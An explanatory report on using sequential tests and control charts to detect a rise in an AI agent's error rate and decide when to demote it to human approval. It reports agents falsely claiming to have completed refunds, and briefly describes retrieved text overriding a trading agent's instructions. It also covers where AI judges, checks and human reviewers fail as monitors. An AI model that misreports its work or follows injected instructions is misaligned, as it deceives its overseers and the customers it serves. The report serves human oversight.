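# Detecting a shift in an AI agent's error rate: sequential tests and control charts for demotion decisions

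## Telling an unlucky mistake from a less reliable agent

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions as well as answering questions. It might pay a refund, edit a file or place an order. Someone has to choose how closely a person supervises those actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability and ranks levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operator (least autonomy) to observer (most). In this framework, even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

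An agent in autonomous mode acts without prior review. A demotion either narrows its permissions or moves it to approval mode, in which a human approves each action before it takes effect.

Published designs already include this kind of demotion. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a trading agent whose model, tools and software have not changed, but whose behaviour suggests that text retrieved from outside has begun to override its instructions. The agent drops to a level where it may propose orders but not execute them. The framework takes as input a finding that the agent has degraded, and does not supply a general detector. Detection is arguably the harder part, because an agent that is working properly also makes mistakes.

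A real decline can be hard to tell from noise. In the spring of 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, complained about its quality for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the problem to three overlapping product changes, with no change to the underlying model weights. Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March, but at first it found them "challenging to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback" and its own tests did not reproduce the problem.

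### A hundred refunds a day

Suppose an agent settles 100 refund requests a day for a shop, and someone later checks every one. While the agent works as well as it did when the shop granted it autonomy, it gets 2% of the requests wrong. This is its baseline error rate, p0. The shop worries that this rate will rise to 6%, the degraded rate, p1. These figures are invented. Error rates this low make the problem difficult because even a degraded agent gets 94% of requests right.

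The error stream is a list of the agent's refunds in the order it made them, with each error written as 1 and each correct refund as 0. The simplest model treats the list as a series of flips of a coin that comes up "error" 2% of the time. At some unknown moment, somebody may swap that coin for one that comes up "error" 6% of the time. The shop sees the results of the flips but can't see which coin produced them.

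Suppose we judge an agent by a single day's total, calling it healthy if it makes three or fewer errors and degraded if it makes four or more. A healthy agent that averages two errors a day will make four or more on about one day in seven, and we will wrongly call it degraded. A degraded agent that averages six will make three or fewer about equally often, and we will wrongly call it healthy.

### What one error proves

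The degraded agent's error rate is 6% and the healthy agent's is 2%, so an error is three times as likely from the degraded agent. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, one error therefore multiplies the odds of degradation by three. If the shop initially put the chance of degradation at 1%, the odds were 1 to 99. After one error they are 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%, so the agent is still probably healthy.

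Each correct refund is weak evidence that the agent is healthy. A degraded agent gets a refund right 94% of the time and a healthy one 98%, so a correct refund multiplies the odds that the agent is degraded by 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96. It takes about 26 correct refunds to cancel one error. A healthy agent averages 49 correct refunds per error, so in the long run the odds fall, while a degraded agent averages fewer than 16, so they rise.

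A full day of work can give strong evidence about whether the agent has become less reliable, or almost none, depending on how many mistakes it made. Each calculation in the table starts from a 1% probability that the agent has become less reliable and treats its error rate as constant all day.

| Errors in 100 refunds | Probability if healthy | Probability if degraded | Odds of degradation multiplied by | 1% suspicion becomes |
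|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 4% | 0.15 | 0.15% |
| 4 | 9% | 13% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 1.1% | 17% | 14.5 | 13% |
| 8 | 0.07% | 11% | 142 | 59% |

Four errors in a day, twice the normal number, are very weak evidence that the agent has degraded. Even after a day with six errors, the average for a degraded agent, the agent is still much more likely to be healthy, because degradation was unlikely to begin with. Two such days in a row would raise the probability of degradation to about 68%.

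The strictest rule is to demote the agent at its first error. This catches a degraded agent quickly, after about 17 refunds on average. But a healthy agent averages one error every 50 refunds, so if the shop restored its autonomy each time, the agent would be demoted about twice a day. Only 13% of a healthy agent's days pass without an error, so adopting this rule effectively means giving up autonomous mode.

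There is a case for demoting an agent after one error when a single error would be a disaster. In *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, a review of how systems can adapt their reliance on large language models, Samani and Atkeson (2026) point out that some errors matter even when they are rare. But their first remedy is an independently verified mechanism that stops such an error from being executed. For example, an agent that could mistakenly refund a million dollars needs a hard limit on payments, whatever its error rate.

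### Putting evidence on a scale

Multiplying odds is clumsy over hundreds of tasks, so statisticians take logarithms and add. The log-likelihood ratio of an outcome is the logarithm of how much more probable that outcome is at the degraded rate than at the baseline rate. With natural logarithms, each refund contributes one of two scores:

- an error: ln(p1/p0) = ln(0.06/0.02) = +1.10
- a correct refund: ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)) = ln(0.94/0.98) = −0.042

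The average score depends on which coin is in play. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of the field, call it a fundamental property of the log-likelihood ratio that its expected value is negative before the change and positive after it. For the refund agent the average is −0.019 per task at baseline. Once the agent has degraded, it is

0.06 × 1.10 − 0.94 × 0.042 ≈ +0.027.

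This second figure is the information per task, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. It measures how fast evidence that the agent has degraded builds up. Each refund adds on average only about a fortieth as much evidence as one error does. The information per task also shrinks quickly as the shift gets smaller. If the agent had slipped only from 2% to 3%, it would be about 0.0022, a twelfth as much, and no choice of method would make up for the difference.

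### Why testing again every day goes wrong

A manager with some training in statistics might use an ordinary significance test instead. The test gives the probability (the p-value) that a healthy agent would produce a total at least as bad as the one observed. If the p-value is below 5%, the manager declares the agent degraded. This wrongly flags a healthy agent at most 5% of the time if the manager runs the test once, on a number of tasks fixed beforehand. A monitor runs the test repeatedly, so the overall chance of wrongly flagging a healthy agent can exceed 5%.

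In the crudest version, the manager tests each day's refunds separately. A healthy agent makes five or more errors on about 5% of days, so a rule that demotes it on such a day will do so about once every 20 days. Testing the running total each day uses all the data, but the risk of a false demotion still builds up, only more slowly. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) calculates the equivalent risk when doctors repeatedly compare two equally good treatments as patients come in, each time at the 5% level. The chance of at least one "significant" difference is 14% after five tests, 19% after ten, 25% after 20 and 37% after 100. Pocock reports broadly similar results for other kinds of data, so a manager who tests the running total daily would have roughly a one-in-four chance of demoting a healthy agent within three weeks.

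Repeated looks raise the false-positive rate because the running total fluctuates. At any one look it is probably within its normal range, but the manager acts the first time it isn't, so each further look adds another chance of a false positive. Successive totals share most of their data, so ten looks give a false-positive rate of 19% rather than the 40% that ten independent tests would give. Given long enough, though, the total will leave its normal range even if the agent hasn't changed. In *Always Valid Inference*, a paper about companies that watch their website experiments on live dashboards, Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) state that stopping the first time the p-value falls below the chosen level gives a false-positive rate of 100% if monitoring can continue indefinitely.

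Recent simulations are consistent with the old table. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), testing data with no true effect 100 times as it came in gave a false positive 37.6% of the time, compared with 5.1% for a single test at the end. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a false positive rate of about 35% by the 2,500th respondent of a simulated survey.

Pocock's solution was to use a stricter significance level at each look, about 1% if there are ten looks. The organisers must fix the number of looks in advance, which they can do for a clinical trial because it has a planned end. An agent may settle refunds for years with no planned end.

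### False alarms and delay

Change detection instead limits how often false alarms occur, because a monitor that runs indefinitely will sometimes raise one. A false alarm is an alarm raised while the error rate is still at baseline, and if it triggers a demotion, that is a false demotion. The average run length to false alarm (ARL0) is the average number of checked tasks before an agent still at baseline sets off the alarm. If an agent is demoted at its first error, ARL0 is 50 tasks. An ARL0 of 10,000 would mean an average of one false alarm per 100 days of refunds.

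The other measure is the detection delay, the number of tasks between the shift and the alarm. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, explain that trying to detect a shift quickly makes one "trigger-happy", while trying too hard to avoid false alarms leads to long delays. It is up to the shop to judge how much harm each kind of mistake does.

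Xie and colleagues illustrate the conflict between quick detection and avoiding false alarms with a simulation. They generated readings with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, then raised the average to 0.1 from the 500th reading onwards. The change is invisible on a plot of the raw readings. A monitor that adds up log-likelihood ratios detected it 60 readings later. With the alarm threshold set half as high, the monitor would have reacted much sooner, but it would also have raised a false alarm at reading 112, long before the change. Whether 60 readings is slow depends on how often readings arrive. Xie and colleagues note that it means two months for daily samples and one second for a sensor that takes 60 a second. For the refund agent it would be a little over half a day.

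When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable detection delay grows only with the logarithm of ARL0 (the average number of tasks before a false alarm), divided by the information per task. For the refund agent, raising ARL0 tenfold adds about ln(10)/0.027, or 86 refunds, to the delay, which is less than a day's work.

### Three questions about the same agent

Much of the research on unreliable agents answers a neighbouring question, and the methods look alike enough to cause confusion.

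One such question is whether the current task is failing. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built monitors that score each step of an agent's run to detect loops, cascading tool errors or drift from the goal. The study covers 2,823 runs. When a run is flagged, the system rolls it back to an earlier step and tries again. This recovered 45% of failures, compared with 16% for a control that only resampled. Dubey's alarms use a cumulative sum, as some methods for monitoring error streams do, but the sum is taken over steps and restarts with each run. Repairing one refund therefore gives the shop little evidence about whether next week's refunds will be worse than last month's.

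Another question is whether the agent is good enough, which requires an estimate of its reliability. Samani and Atkeson give the example of a test in which the language model GPT-4 wrote plans for rearranging blocks. It produced valid plans for 40 of 100 problems at the first attempt, so its estimated reliability as a planner is 0.40, which a designer can compare with the reliability the job requires. They add that such tests estimate reliability only for inputs like those tested.

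This section is about whether the agent's error rate has changed, which is a separate question from whether the agent is good enough. An agent that has had a 6% error rate since its first day has not changed, though perhaps it should never have been given autonomous mode. If another agent's rate rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, it makes errors three times as often but is still more reliable than the refund agent when that agent is working normally. Change matters for demotion because the shop granted autonomy based on the agent's past record, and after a shift that record no longer describes the agent.

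A long-run estimate also won't reveal the shift by itself. For example, a refund agent might have made 200 errors in 10,000 tasks, a rate of 2%. If its error rate then rises to 6% and it makes 18 errors over the next three days instead of the usual six, its lifetime error rate rises only to 2.1%.

### From factory charts to language models

The methods come from manufacturing. Walter Shewhart, at Bell Labs, introduced the control chart in a 1924 memo. Engineers plot a measurement from each batch and investigate when a point falls outside the limits of ordinary variation. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald, at Columbia University, developed tests that weigh each observation as it arrives and stop once there is enough evidence, including the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). In 1954, E. S. Page of Cambridge published the cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), which accumulates evidence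 across observations and so detects small shifts that Shewhart's chart tends to miss. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky date the efficient detection procedures to the 1950s and 1960s and credit Shewhart and Wald with the underlying ideas.

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that statisticians should treat the trustworthy deployment of language models as a problem of statistical process control, the discipline that grew out of Shewhart's charts. One then asks whether a deployed system's behavior has changed, rather than whether a particular answer is good. To do this, one scores each completed interaction, learns how the scores behave in normal operation, and raises an alarm when a statistic computed from them crosses a threshold. The alarm may lead to recalibration, an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature. The error stream is about the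 simplest score one could use.

Xie's article is a short position piece and reports no experiment, so it cannot show that such monitors work well on real agents. Its main argument for them is still sound. A deployed system can change through its model, retrieval sources, tools, users or governing policies, and a test before release does not cover later changes. The Claude Code episode fits this argument.

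The article also warns that successive outcomes are often not independent like coin flips, because users adapt to earlier replies and tools create feedback loops. One confusingly worded promotion might lead an otherwise unchanged refund agent to make ten errors in an afternoon. A monitor that treats them as ten separate flips will triple the odds of degradation for each error, multiplying the odds by 59,049 in total, even though all ten errors came from a single piece of bad luck.

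## Recording the agent's errors

So far in the example, every refund has been judged correctly and immediately. A real shop has to decide what counts as one task and what counts as an error, find a person or program to judge, and wait for the verdict. Poor choices can make detection many times slower, and some hide a decline completely.

### What to count

To settle a refund, the agent reads the request, looks up the order, applies the returns policy, pays the customer and sends them a message. The error stream could have one entry per step, one per action that changes something outside the agent (here, the payment and the message), or one per finished task. Recording each step gives the most entries, but if the agent looks up the wrong order, every later step is wrong too, and the four errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

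Step labels are also less reliable than they look. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied records of failed runs labeled with the step at which failure became unavoidable. Guessing the last step every time, without reading the run, matched the label in 67% to 96% of cases. The same guess did little better than chance on failures where replaying the run could confirm the decisive step. The high scores came from how people had written the labels.

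Some errors span several steps. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a customer of a coffee-ordering agent who asks for a total, asks two questions about caffeine, and then confirms the order. Whether the agent confirmed the right thing depends on a proposal it made three turns earlier. For a demotion decision, it is usually best to count errors per finished task. Counting them per action makes more sense when one task bundles many separate actions, such as a batch of 50 payments.

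*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations for cases where the agent said it had completed an action, such as a refund, but the database had no record of it. This "false success" made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks. A shop that relied on the agent's closing message would therefore record many errors as successes, so it should check the message against the payment system.

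An agent can also reach the right result while breaking procedure. Cao and colleagues, whom Advani cites, found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that a benchmark had counted as successes. Suppose the refund agent skips an identity check and the customer turns out to be genuine. Whether the shop counts that as an error could change the recorded rate far more than a slip from 2% to 6% would. The shop should write down its definition of an error before it measures the baseline and then keep to it, because if it adopts a stricter one halfway through, the recorded rate will rise as if the agent had become less reliable.

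### Errors too serious to count

According to Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, the need for immediate detection depends on the stakes of an agent's actions, whether they can be reversed, and the agent's tools and memory. The paper lists financial transactions among the irreversible actions, but a shop can still afford a few small overpayments while it gathers evidence. If the agent sends one customer's card details to another, the shop needs to act without waiting for a second case.

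Waiting for errors to accumulate before acting makes sense only while another error would do less harm than a needless demotion. The shop should list in advance the kinds of error that are too harmful to wait for a second one, and act on any one of them whatever the error rate. Published frameworks often build such triggers into their tiers of autonomy. The shop should still record each of these errors as a 1 in the error stream. The list has to stay short, or the shop will demote healthy agents after a single error.

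### Waiting for the verdict

A program can compare a payment with an order in seconds, but a customer may take weeks to complain. If the shop waits 14 days for complaints before it closes the record on a refund, the wait adds 1,400 refunds to the detection delay, whichever statistical test the shop uses. A degraded agent makes 84 errors in that time, 56 more than a healthy one.

Late verdicts can also distort the stream. A refund that nobody has complained about yet may still be wrong. If the shop enters a 0 for it straight away, the most recent days always look the best, which can hide a new decline. Entering complaints at once but successes only after two weeks makes those days look the worst, because all their entries are errors. It is safer to leave every entry blank until the waiting period ends, then fill in the verdicts in the order the agent did the tasks. The shop can also record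 verdicts from a faster source, even an incomplete one, as a separate stream.

### Where verdicts come from

Complaints and reversed payments are the easiest source of error records to collect, because customers and staff produce them anyway. They are also biased toward underpayments, because customers who receive too much mostly don't complain.

People notice failures that tests miss. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a production agent system with 4,286 tests and 827 governance checks. Nearly all of them kept passing during most of the system's silent failures. The most productive detector was a person looking at the product as a user would. The paper acknowledges that the failures it collected were ones the tests had missed, so the comparison favours the person.

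Deterministic checks are ordinary programs that apply a fixed rule. For refunds, a check might confirm that the order exists and that the payment doesn't exceed the price. Dubey, whose repair experiment appeared in the previous section, measured how well such checks work on a corpus of runs spanning 25 datasets, three small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey planted many of the failures, for instance by corrupting what a tool returned.

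One check recomputed each run's stated total from the tool results the run had received, and it caught 60% of failures. Adding a second check, that the agent had made every required call, raised this to 96%, and neither check flagged any of 63 healthy runs. Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting those same failures, so a later set of 120 runs, with the checks unchanged, is a fairer test. In that set, the first check caught 54% of failures and the two together caught 93%, with no false flags among 64 healthy runs. This is a strong result, but zero false flags in 127 healthy runs is still compatible with a false-flag rate of up to about 2.3%, which is higher than the refund agent's baseline error rate. The checks also can't detect a plausible wrong number, such as a wrong order value returned by the lookup, because the total still adds up.

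An AI judge is a language model that reads the record of a task and gives a verdict. It can assess things that no simple rule covers, such as whether the agent understood the customer. Dubey first assumed a judge that caught 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 2% of healthy cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested on 161 labelled prompts, caught 54.8% of failures and wrongly flagged 5.2% of healthy cases. It caught all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal but only 18% of the cases with corrupted context, so its overall catch rate depends on how common each type of failure is.

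Advani found that AI judges are weak at spotting false successes. The test measured how likely a judge was to give a randomly chosen false success a more suspicious score than a genuine one. Guessing would score 0.5, and across five judge models and five ways of prompting them, none scored above 0.65, even when the prompt included the task's full specification. The judges tended to accept confident closing language as proof of completion. A simple classifier that Advani trained on word patterns reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, though these came from the same benchmark. Dubey and Advani both tested models that are no longer the newest, so a stronger judge may do better, but the shop can find out only by measuring its own judge.

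Seeded test cases are made-up tasks with known answers that the shop adds to the agent's queue. The shop can score each answer immediately, and the difficulty stays constant, so a rise in errors can't come from harder requests. The shop must make sure that a seeded refund moves no real money. The larger drawback is that the seeded cases may not include the situation in which the agent has got worse, as happened at first with Anthropic's tests of Claude Code. Repeating the same 20 cases every day also yields less evidence than using 20 new ones, since an agent that passed a case yesterday will probably pass it today.

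In a random audit, a person carefully checks a random sample of tasks. This is the most trustworthy source of error data and the most expensive per verdict. If the shop audits 5% of refunds, the monitor receives five verdicts a day instead of 100, and the delay counted in tasks grows twentyfold. A method that needs 150 checked refunds to detect the shift would take a day and a half if every refund were checked, but a month with 5% audits. The degraded agent would make about 180 errors in that month.

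### What a noisy judge costs

An AI judge can look at every refund, which seems far better than auditing one in 20. Its mistakes use up much of that advantage. Suppose a judge catches a share s of errors and wrongly flags a share f of correct refunds. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relation between true and observed rates, which for errors reads

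recorded rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate).

Putting Dubey's measured rates into the refund example, with s = 0.548 and f = 0.052, gives

- healthy agent: 0.548 × 0.02 + 0.052 × 0.98 = 0.0110 + 0.0510 ≈ 6.2%
- degraded agent: 0.548 × 0.06 + 0.052 × 0.94 = 0.0329 + 0.0489 ≈ 8.2%

A threefold rise in errors has become a rise of about a third. While the agent is healthy, the judge flags about six refunds a day and only one of them is a real error. Each flag multiplies the odds of degradation by 1.3, whereas a confirmed error multiplied them by three. The information per task is now

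0.0818 × ln(0.0818/0.0619) + 0.9182 × ln(0.9182/0.9381) ≈ 0.0031,

compared with 0.0267 when every verdict is correct. That is about 8.6 times less, and for the same ARL0 the detection delay grows by roughly the same factor.

This judge's false flags reduce the information more than the 45% of errors it misses. The 5.2% false-flag rate alone would cut the information by a factor of 2.8, compared with 1.9 for the missed errors alone. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds a similar pattern in estimates of the prevalence of rare violations, where the false-positive rate dominates the bias more as the violations become rarer.

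Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, scored 80 runs of an airline-service agent with an AI judge and with a trusted reference that relied mainly on the final state of the database. The judge passed only 10% of the failed runs, so it caught far more failures than Dubey's judge did, but it also rejected 21% of the good runs. In the refund example, it would do worse than Dubey's judge.

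| Source of verdicts | Errors caught | Correct refunds flagged | Recorded rate, healthy → degraded | Information per refund | Delay multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect check of every refund | 100% | 0% | 2% → 6% | 0.0267 | 1 |
| Dubey's check of totals | 60% | 0% | 1.2% → 3.6% | 0.0158 | 1.7 |
| Dubey's AI judge | 54.8% | 5.2% | 6.2% → 8.2% | 0.0031 | 8.6 |
| Wang and Qi's AI judge | 90% | 21% | 22.4% → 25.1% | 0.0021 | 12.5 |
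| Perfect audit of a random 5% | 100% of those audited | 0% | 2% → 6% | 0.0013 | 20 |

These rates come from other kinds of task, so the table is an illustration, not a forecast for a real shop. The measured rates are also uncertain. The 95% interval for Dubey's false-flag rate is 2% to 13%, which corresponds to a loss of information from about fourfold to about 24-fold. Still, the check of totals and Dubey's judge catch similar shares of errors, and the check yields five times as much information because it raised no false flags. A careful audit of about 12% of refunds would provide as much information as that judge's verdicts on all of them.

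Anyone who knows s and f can get an unbiased estimate of the true error rate by subtracting f from the recorded rate and dividing by s − f, which is 0.496 here. This doesn't restore the lost information, because the division also doubles every random fluctuation, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. Estimating s is also laborious. A healthy refund agent makes 50 errors in 2,500 refunds, so someone would have to check about 2,500 refunds to see how the judge treats 50 errors.

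### Why a judge needs checking again

A monitor's error rates are specific to the deployment in which they were measured. Dubey calibrated a statistical monitor, which learns what healthy runs look like, on agents built on a small model, Qwen 2.5. When applied to Llama 3.1 agents with matching tasks and tools, the monitor raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs and barely distinguished failures from successes, scoring 0.527 where guessing scores 0.5. After recalibration on the Llama agents' own healthy runs, it scored 0.885. The deterministic checks caught all 110 of the Llama agents' failures and flagged none of their ten healthy runs without recalibration.

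AI judges can also miss successes when runs are long. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges grading agents that browse the web. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes on the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% on the longest third. If customers began to send the refund agent longer and more complicated requests, a judge like these would reject more correct refunds, and the recorded error rate would rise even though the agent had not changed.

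Their remedy combines the judge with random audits. For each refund, the shop uses the judge's output to predict the verdict a person would give. If a person audits that refund, the shop subtracts the prediction from the person's verdict, divides the difference by the probability of an audit, and adds the result to the prediction. With 5% audits, each difference is multiplied by 20 to account for the 19 unaudited refunds for every audited one. The average of these figures over all refunds is an unbiased estimate of the error rate even if the judge is poor, because a poor judge only makes the estimate noisier. In simulations with 12% audits, the estimated rate was off by about two percentage points on average. A correction based only on the judge's measured error rates for each type of task was off by 19 points with 600 labelled examples and by eight points with 4,800.

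Audits also reveal when a judge has stopped working. Wang and Qi examined an AI judge that scored how varied a set of training data was. It was instructed to penalise sets dominated by a few tasks, but it returned exactly 0.250 in all 40 runs, at different levels of imbalance, with no error message. They suggest removing from the input the property a judge is supposed to measure and checking whether the score changes.

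In Zhang, Wang and Lei's study of a coffee-ordering agent, the automatic gate did not fail any of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125. Its form had no category for mistakes about the cart or the confirmation step, so it filed nearly all of those under "brand voice", and the gate never read the form. No formula can recover the agent's error rate from gate results that show no failures.

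### When reviewers stop looking

If staff corrections are used to measure an agent's errors, a falling correction rate might mean that the agent has improved or that staff have stopped reading its work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, 11,429 reviews in all. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. If change requests had been counted as errors, the agents' error rate would have appeared to halve.

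The agents may have improved. Developers updated them during the seven-month study, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. The researchers favour habituation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over roughly the same period, which is evidence against a general relaxation of standards. But that pattern is also consistent with a real improvement in the agents, so the evidence for habituation is only suggestive.

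Even the possibility that reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors is a serious problem for a monitor, because it can hide a rise in the agent's error rate. If the refund agent's error rate rises from 2% to 6% while its reviewers' catch rate falls from 90% to 30%, the recorded error rate stays at 1.8%.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists warning signs, including review times that drop while approval rates stay the same and reviewers disagreeing with the agent less often. It also suggests rotating people between tasks. A more direct test is to plant known errors in the reviewers' queue and record how many they catch. If a reviewer catches nine of ten planted errors in March but only three of ten in June, June's low correction rate is weak evidence about the agent's error rate.

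### When only some tasks are reviewed

Even attentive reviewers distort the record if they choose which tasks to look at. Hospitals have a well-studied version of this problem. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that predicts which patients will develop a complication. Doctors treat the patients it rates as high-risk, and when the treatment prevents a complication, a correct prediction looks wrong. Counting only untreated patients avoids this, but the model rated most of them as low-risk, so the count leaves out the high-risk patients, for whom its mistakes may matter most.

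In the simulations, the model deteriorated most among high-risk patients. When doctors trusted the model more, they treated more of these patients, and detection generally took longer. One standard correction gives extra weight to the few high-risk patients who go untreated, but when trust was high it failed to detect the deterioration because there were almost no such patients.

Feng and colleagues instead track outcomes among untreated patients separately at each level of predicted risk. They prove that this is valid if, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to how the patient would have fared untreated. It is also valid if the distortion caused by selection, whatever its size, stays constant over time. Both conditions are hard to verify, and a hospital that changes its treatment policy may violate both.

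The same problem can easily arise in the refund example. Suppose staff take over the 20 hardest refunds each day and correct them before payment. The agent's proposals are wrong for 6% of these and 1% of the other 80, or 2% overall. Its error rate on the hard refunds then rises to 26%. The overall rate is now 6%, but the rate among refunds paid without review is still 1%.

The hospital can't see what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment, but the shop can keep the agent's proposed refund on file after a person overrules it. The shop should log the proposal and the final payment separately and grade the proposal. It should also record why someone checked each task, because a random audit can represent all refunds but checks prompted by a complaint or a large amount can't.

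### Detecting a decline without verdicts

Sometimes verdicts come too late or cost too much to be useful. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) try to detect a rise in a model's errors from its inputs alone. They train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each input. These predictions are poor, so the method uses them only to sort cases into likely high-error and likely low-error. On labelled data, it picks the cut-off that catches the most high-error cases while keeping false flags below a fifth of all flags. In operation, it measures the share of cases above the cut-off, subtracts the share of false flags found on the labelled data, and allows a margin for chance that remains valid however often the result is checked. It raises an alarm when the result exceeds the original level.

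The guarantee against false alarms depends on one assumption, that cases which look risky but are fine do not, on average, become more common in operation than they were in the labelled data. Amoukou and colleagues found that this held in about half of the shifts they tested. In the rest, the excess was often below one percentage point, which they consider very small. That may be true for their applications, but for the refund agent, one point is half the baseline rate and a quarter of the shift that must be detected.

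On artificial shifts in four datasets, the method detected 83% of harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data, with a model trained on one state's data and applied to other states and later years, it detected 48% of harmful changes, and about 2% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that averaged the predicted errors detected 1%.

A more basic limit for agents is that a predictor using only the customer's request can detect that requests have become harder, but not that the agent has changed. If a software update makes the agent err more often on the same requests, the predictor's output stays the same. Amoukou and colleagues note that any quantity correlated with error could replace the predictor, so a shop might use a signal from the agent's own output. It would then have to show that the signal still correlates with errors after an update.

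Later work has taken two directions. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, generate many slightly different variants of a model's final layer and measure how strongly they disagree with the original. Unusually strong disagreement on a batch of new inputs suggests the model is unreliable on them. This method requires access to the model's internals, which a business using a commercial model rarely has. The test also allows a fixed false-positive rate for each batch, so with daily batches the false alarms accumulate, as they do for the manager who tests every day.

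In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a small number of true labels because, they argue, label-free methods rest on assumptions that are hard to validate and usually need many samples. Their monitor averages an AI judge's verdicts on the unlabelled cases and corrects that average for the judge's bias, measured on the labelled cases, much as Ameur and colleagues do. The monitor's false-alarm guarantee holds no matter how inaccurate the judge is.

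They tested the combined monitor on a question-answering model with one true label for every 15 unlabelled cases, close to a 5% audit. The model's error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, and a monitor that used only the true labels did so at about step 530. Stronger judges shortened the delay further. In a similar test on images, the combined monitor took about 160 steps and the labels-only monitor about 200. A label-free method raised no alarm before the experiment ended.

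## Setting the normal error rate and allowing for harder tasks

The refund example has so far assumed a known baseline error rate of 2%. A real shop has to estimate this rate, usually from a trial period in which a person must approve each of the agent's actions. The shop also has to account for how hard the requests are, because an agent that receives harder requests will make more errors even if the agent itself hasn't changed.

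### How much a trial reveals

Suppose the agent settles 100 refunds in its trial and gets every one right. An agent that errs 1% of the time would manage this in 37% of trials, and one that errs 2% of the time in 13%, so a clean record doesn't show that the baseline rate is close to zero. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, statisticians conventionally look for the rate at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance. If the error rate is p, the chance of n correct refunds in a row is (1 − p)^n, so the limit satisfies

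(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 refunds without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, and the shop would need 600 in a row to lower that limit to 0.5%.

Ten errors in 500 refunds give a rate of 2%, with a 95% range from about 1% to 3.6%. An agent with a true rate at the lower end would make ten or more errors in only about 2.5% of trials, and one at the upper end would make ten or fewer equally rarely. The width of the range relative to the estimate depends mainly on the number of errors, not the number of refunds. With k errors, the range extends roughly a fraction 2/√k of the estimate either side of it, which is 63% for ten errors and 20% for 100. A healthy refund agent takes 50 days to make 100 errors, and a more reliable agent's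 error rate would take longer to measure this precisely.

### Utah's staged trial

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. The pilot has three stages, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, of up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

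In this report's terms, the system moves from approval mode to autonomous mode after 100 cases. If we assume one prescription per patient and count each disagreement as an error, the 95% target allows five errors in the first 100 cases and 25 in the next 500.

| True error rate | Chance of meeting the target over 100 cases | Chance of meeting it over 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | nearly 100% |
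| 5% | 62% | 55% |
| 6% | 44% | 20% |
| 8% | 18% | under 1% |
| 10% | 6% | nearly 0% |

The first stage would usually stop a system that gets 10% of prescriptions wrong. A system with a 6% error rate would pass that stage almost half the time, but only about one such system in 11 would pass both stages. Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of error, since two competent physicians may choose different creams for the same patient.

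The rule of three also applies to the other target. No serious adverse events among 100 patients is compatible with a rate of up to 3%, and none among 500 with a rate of up to 0.6%. The 3% limit is for the system and two physicians together, because any prescription that harmed a patient in that stage would have got past both physicians. Nolla chose acne partly because it considers the condition low-risk. These limits would be far too loose for a drug with dangerous side effects.

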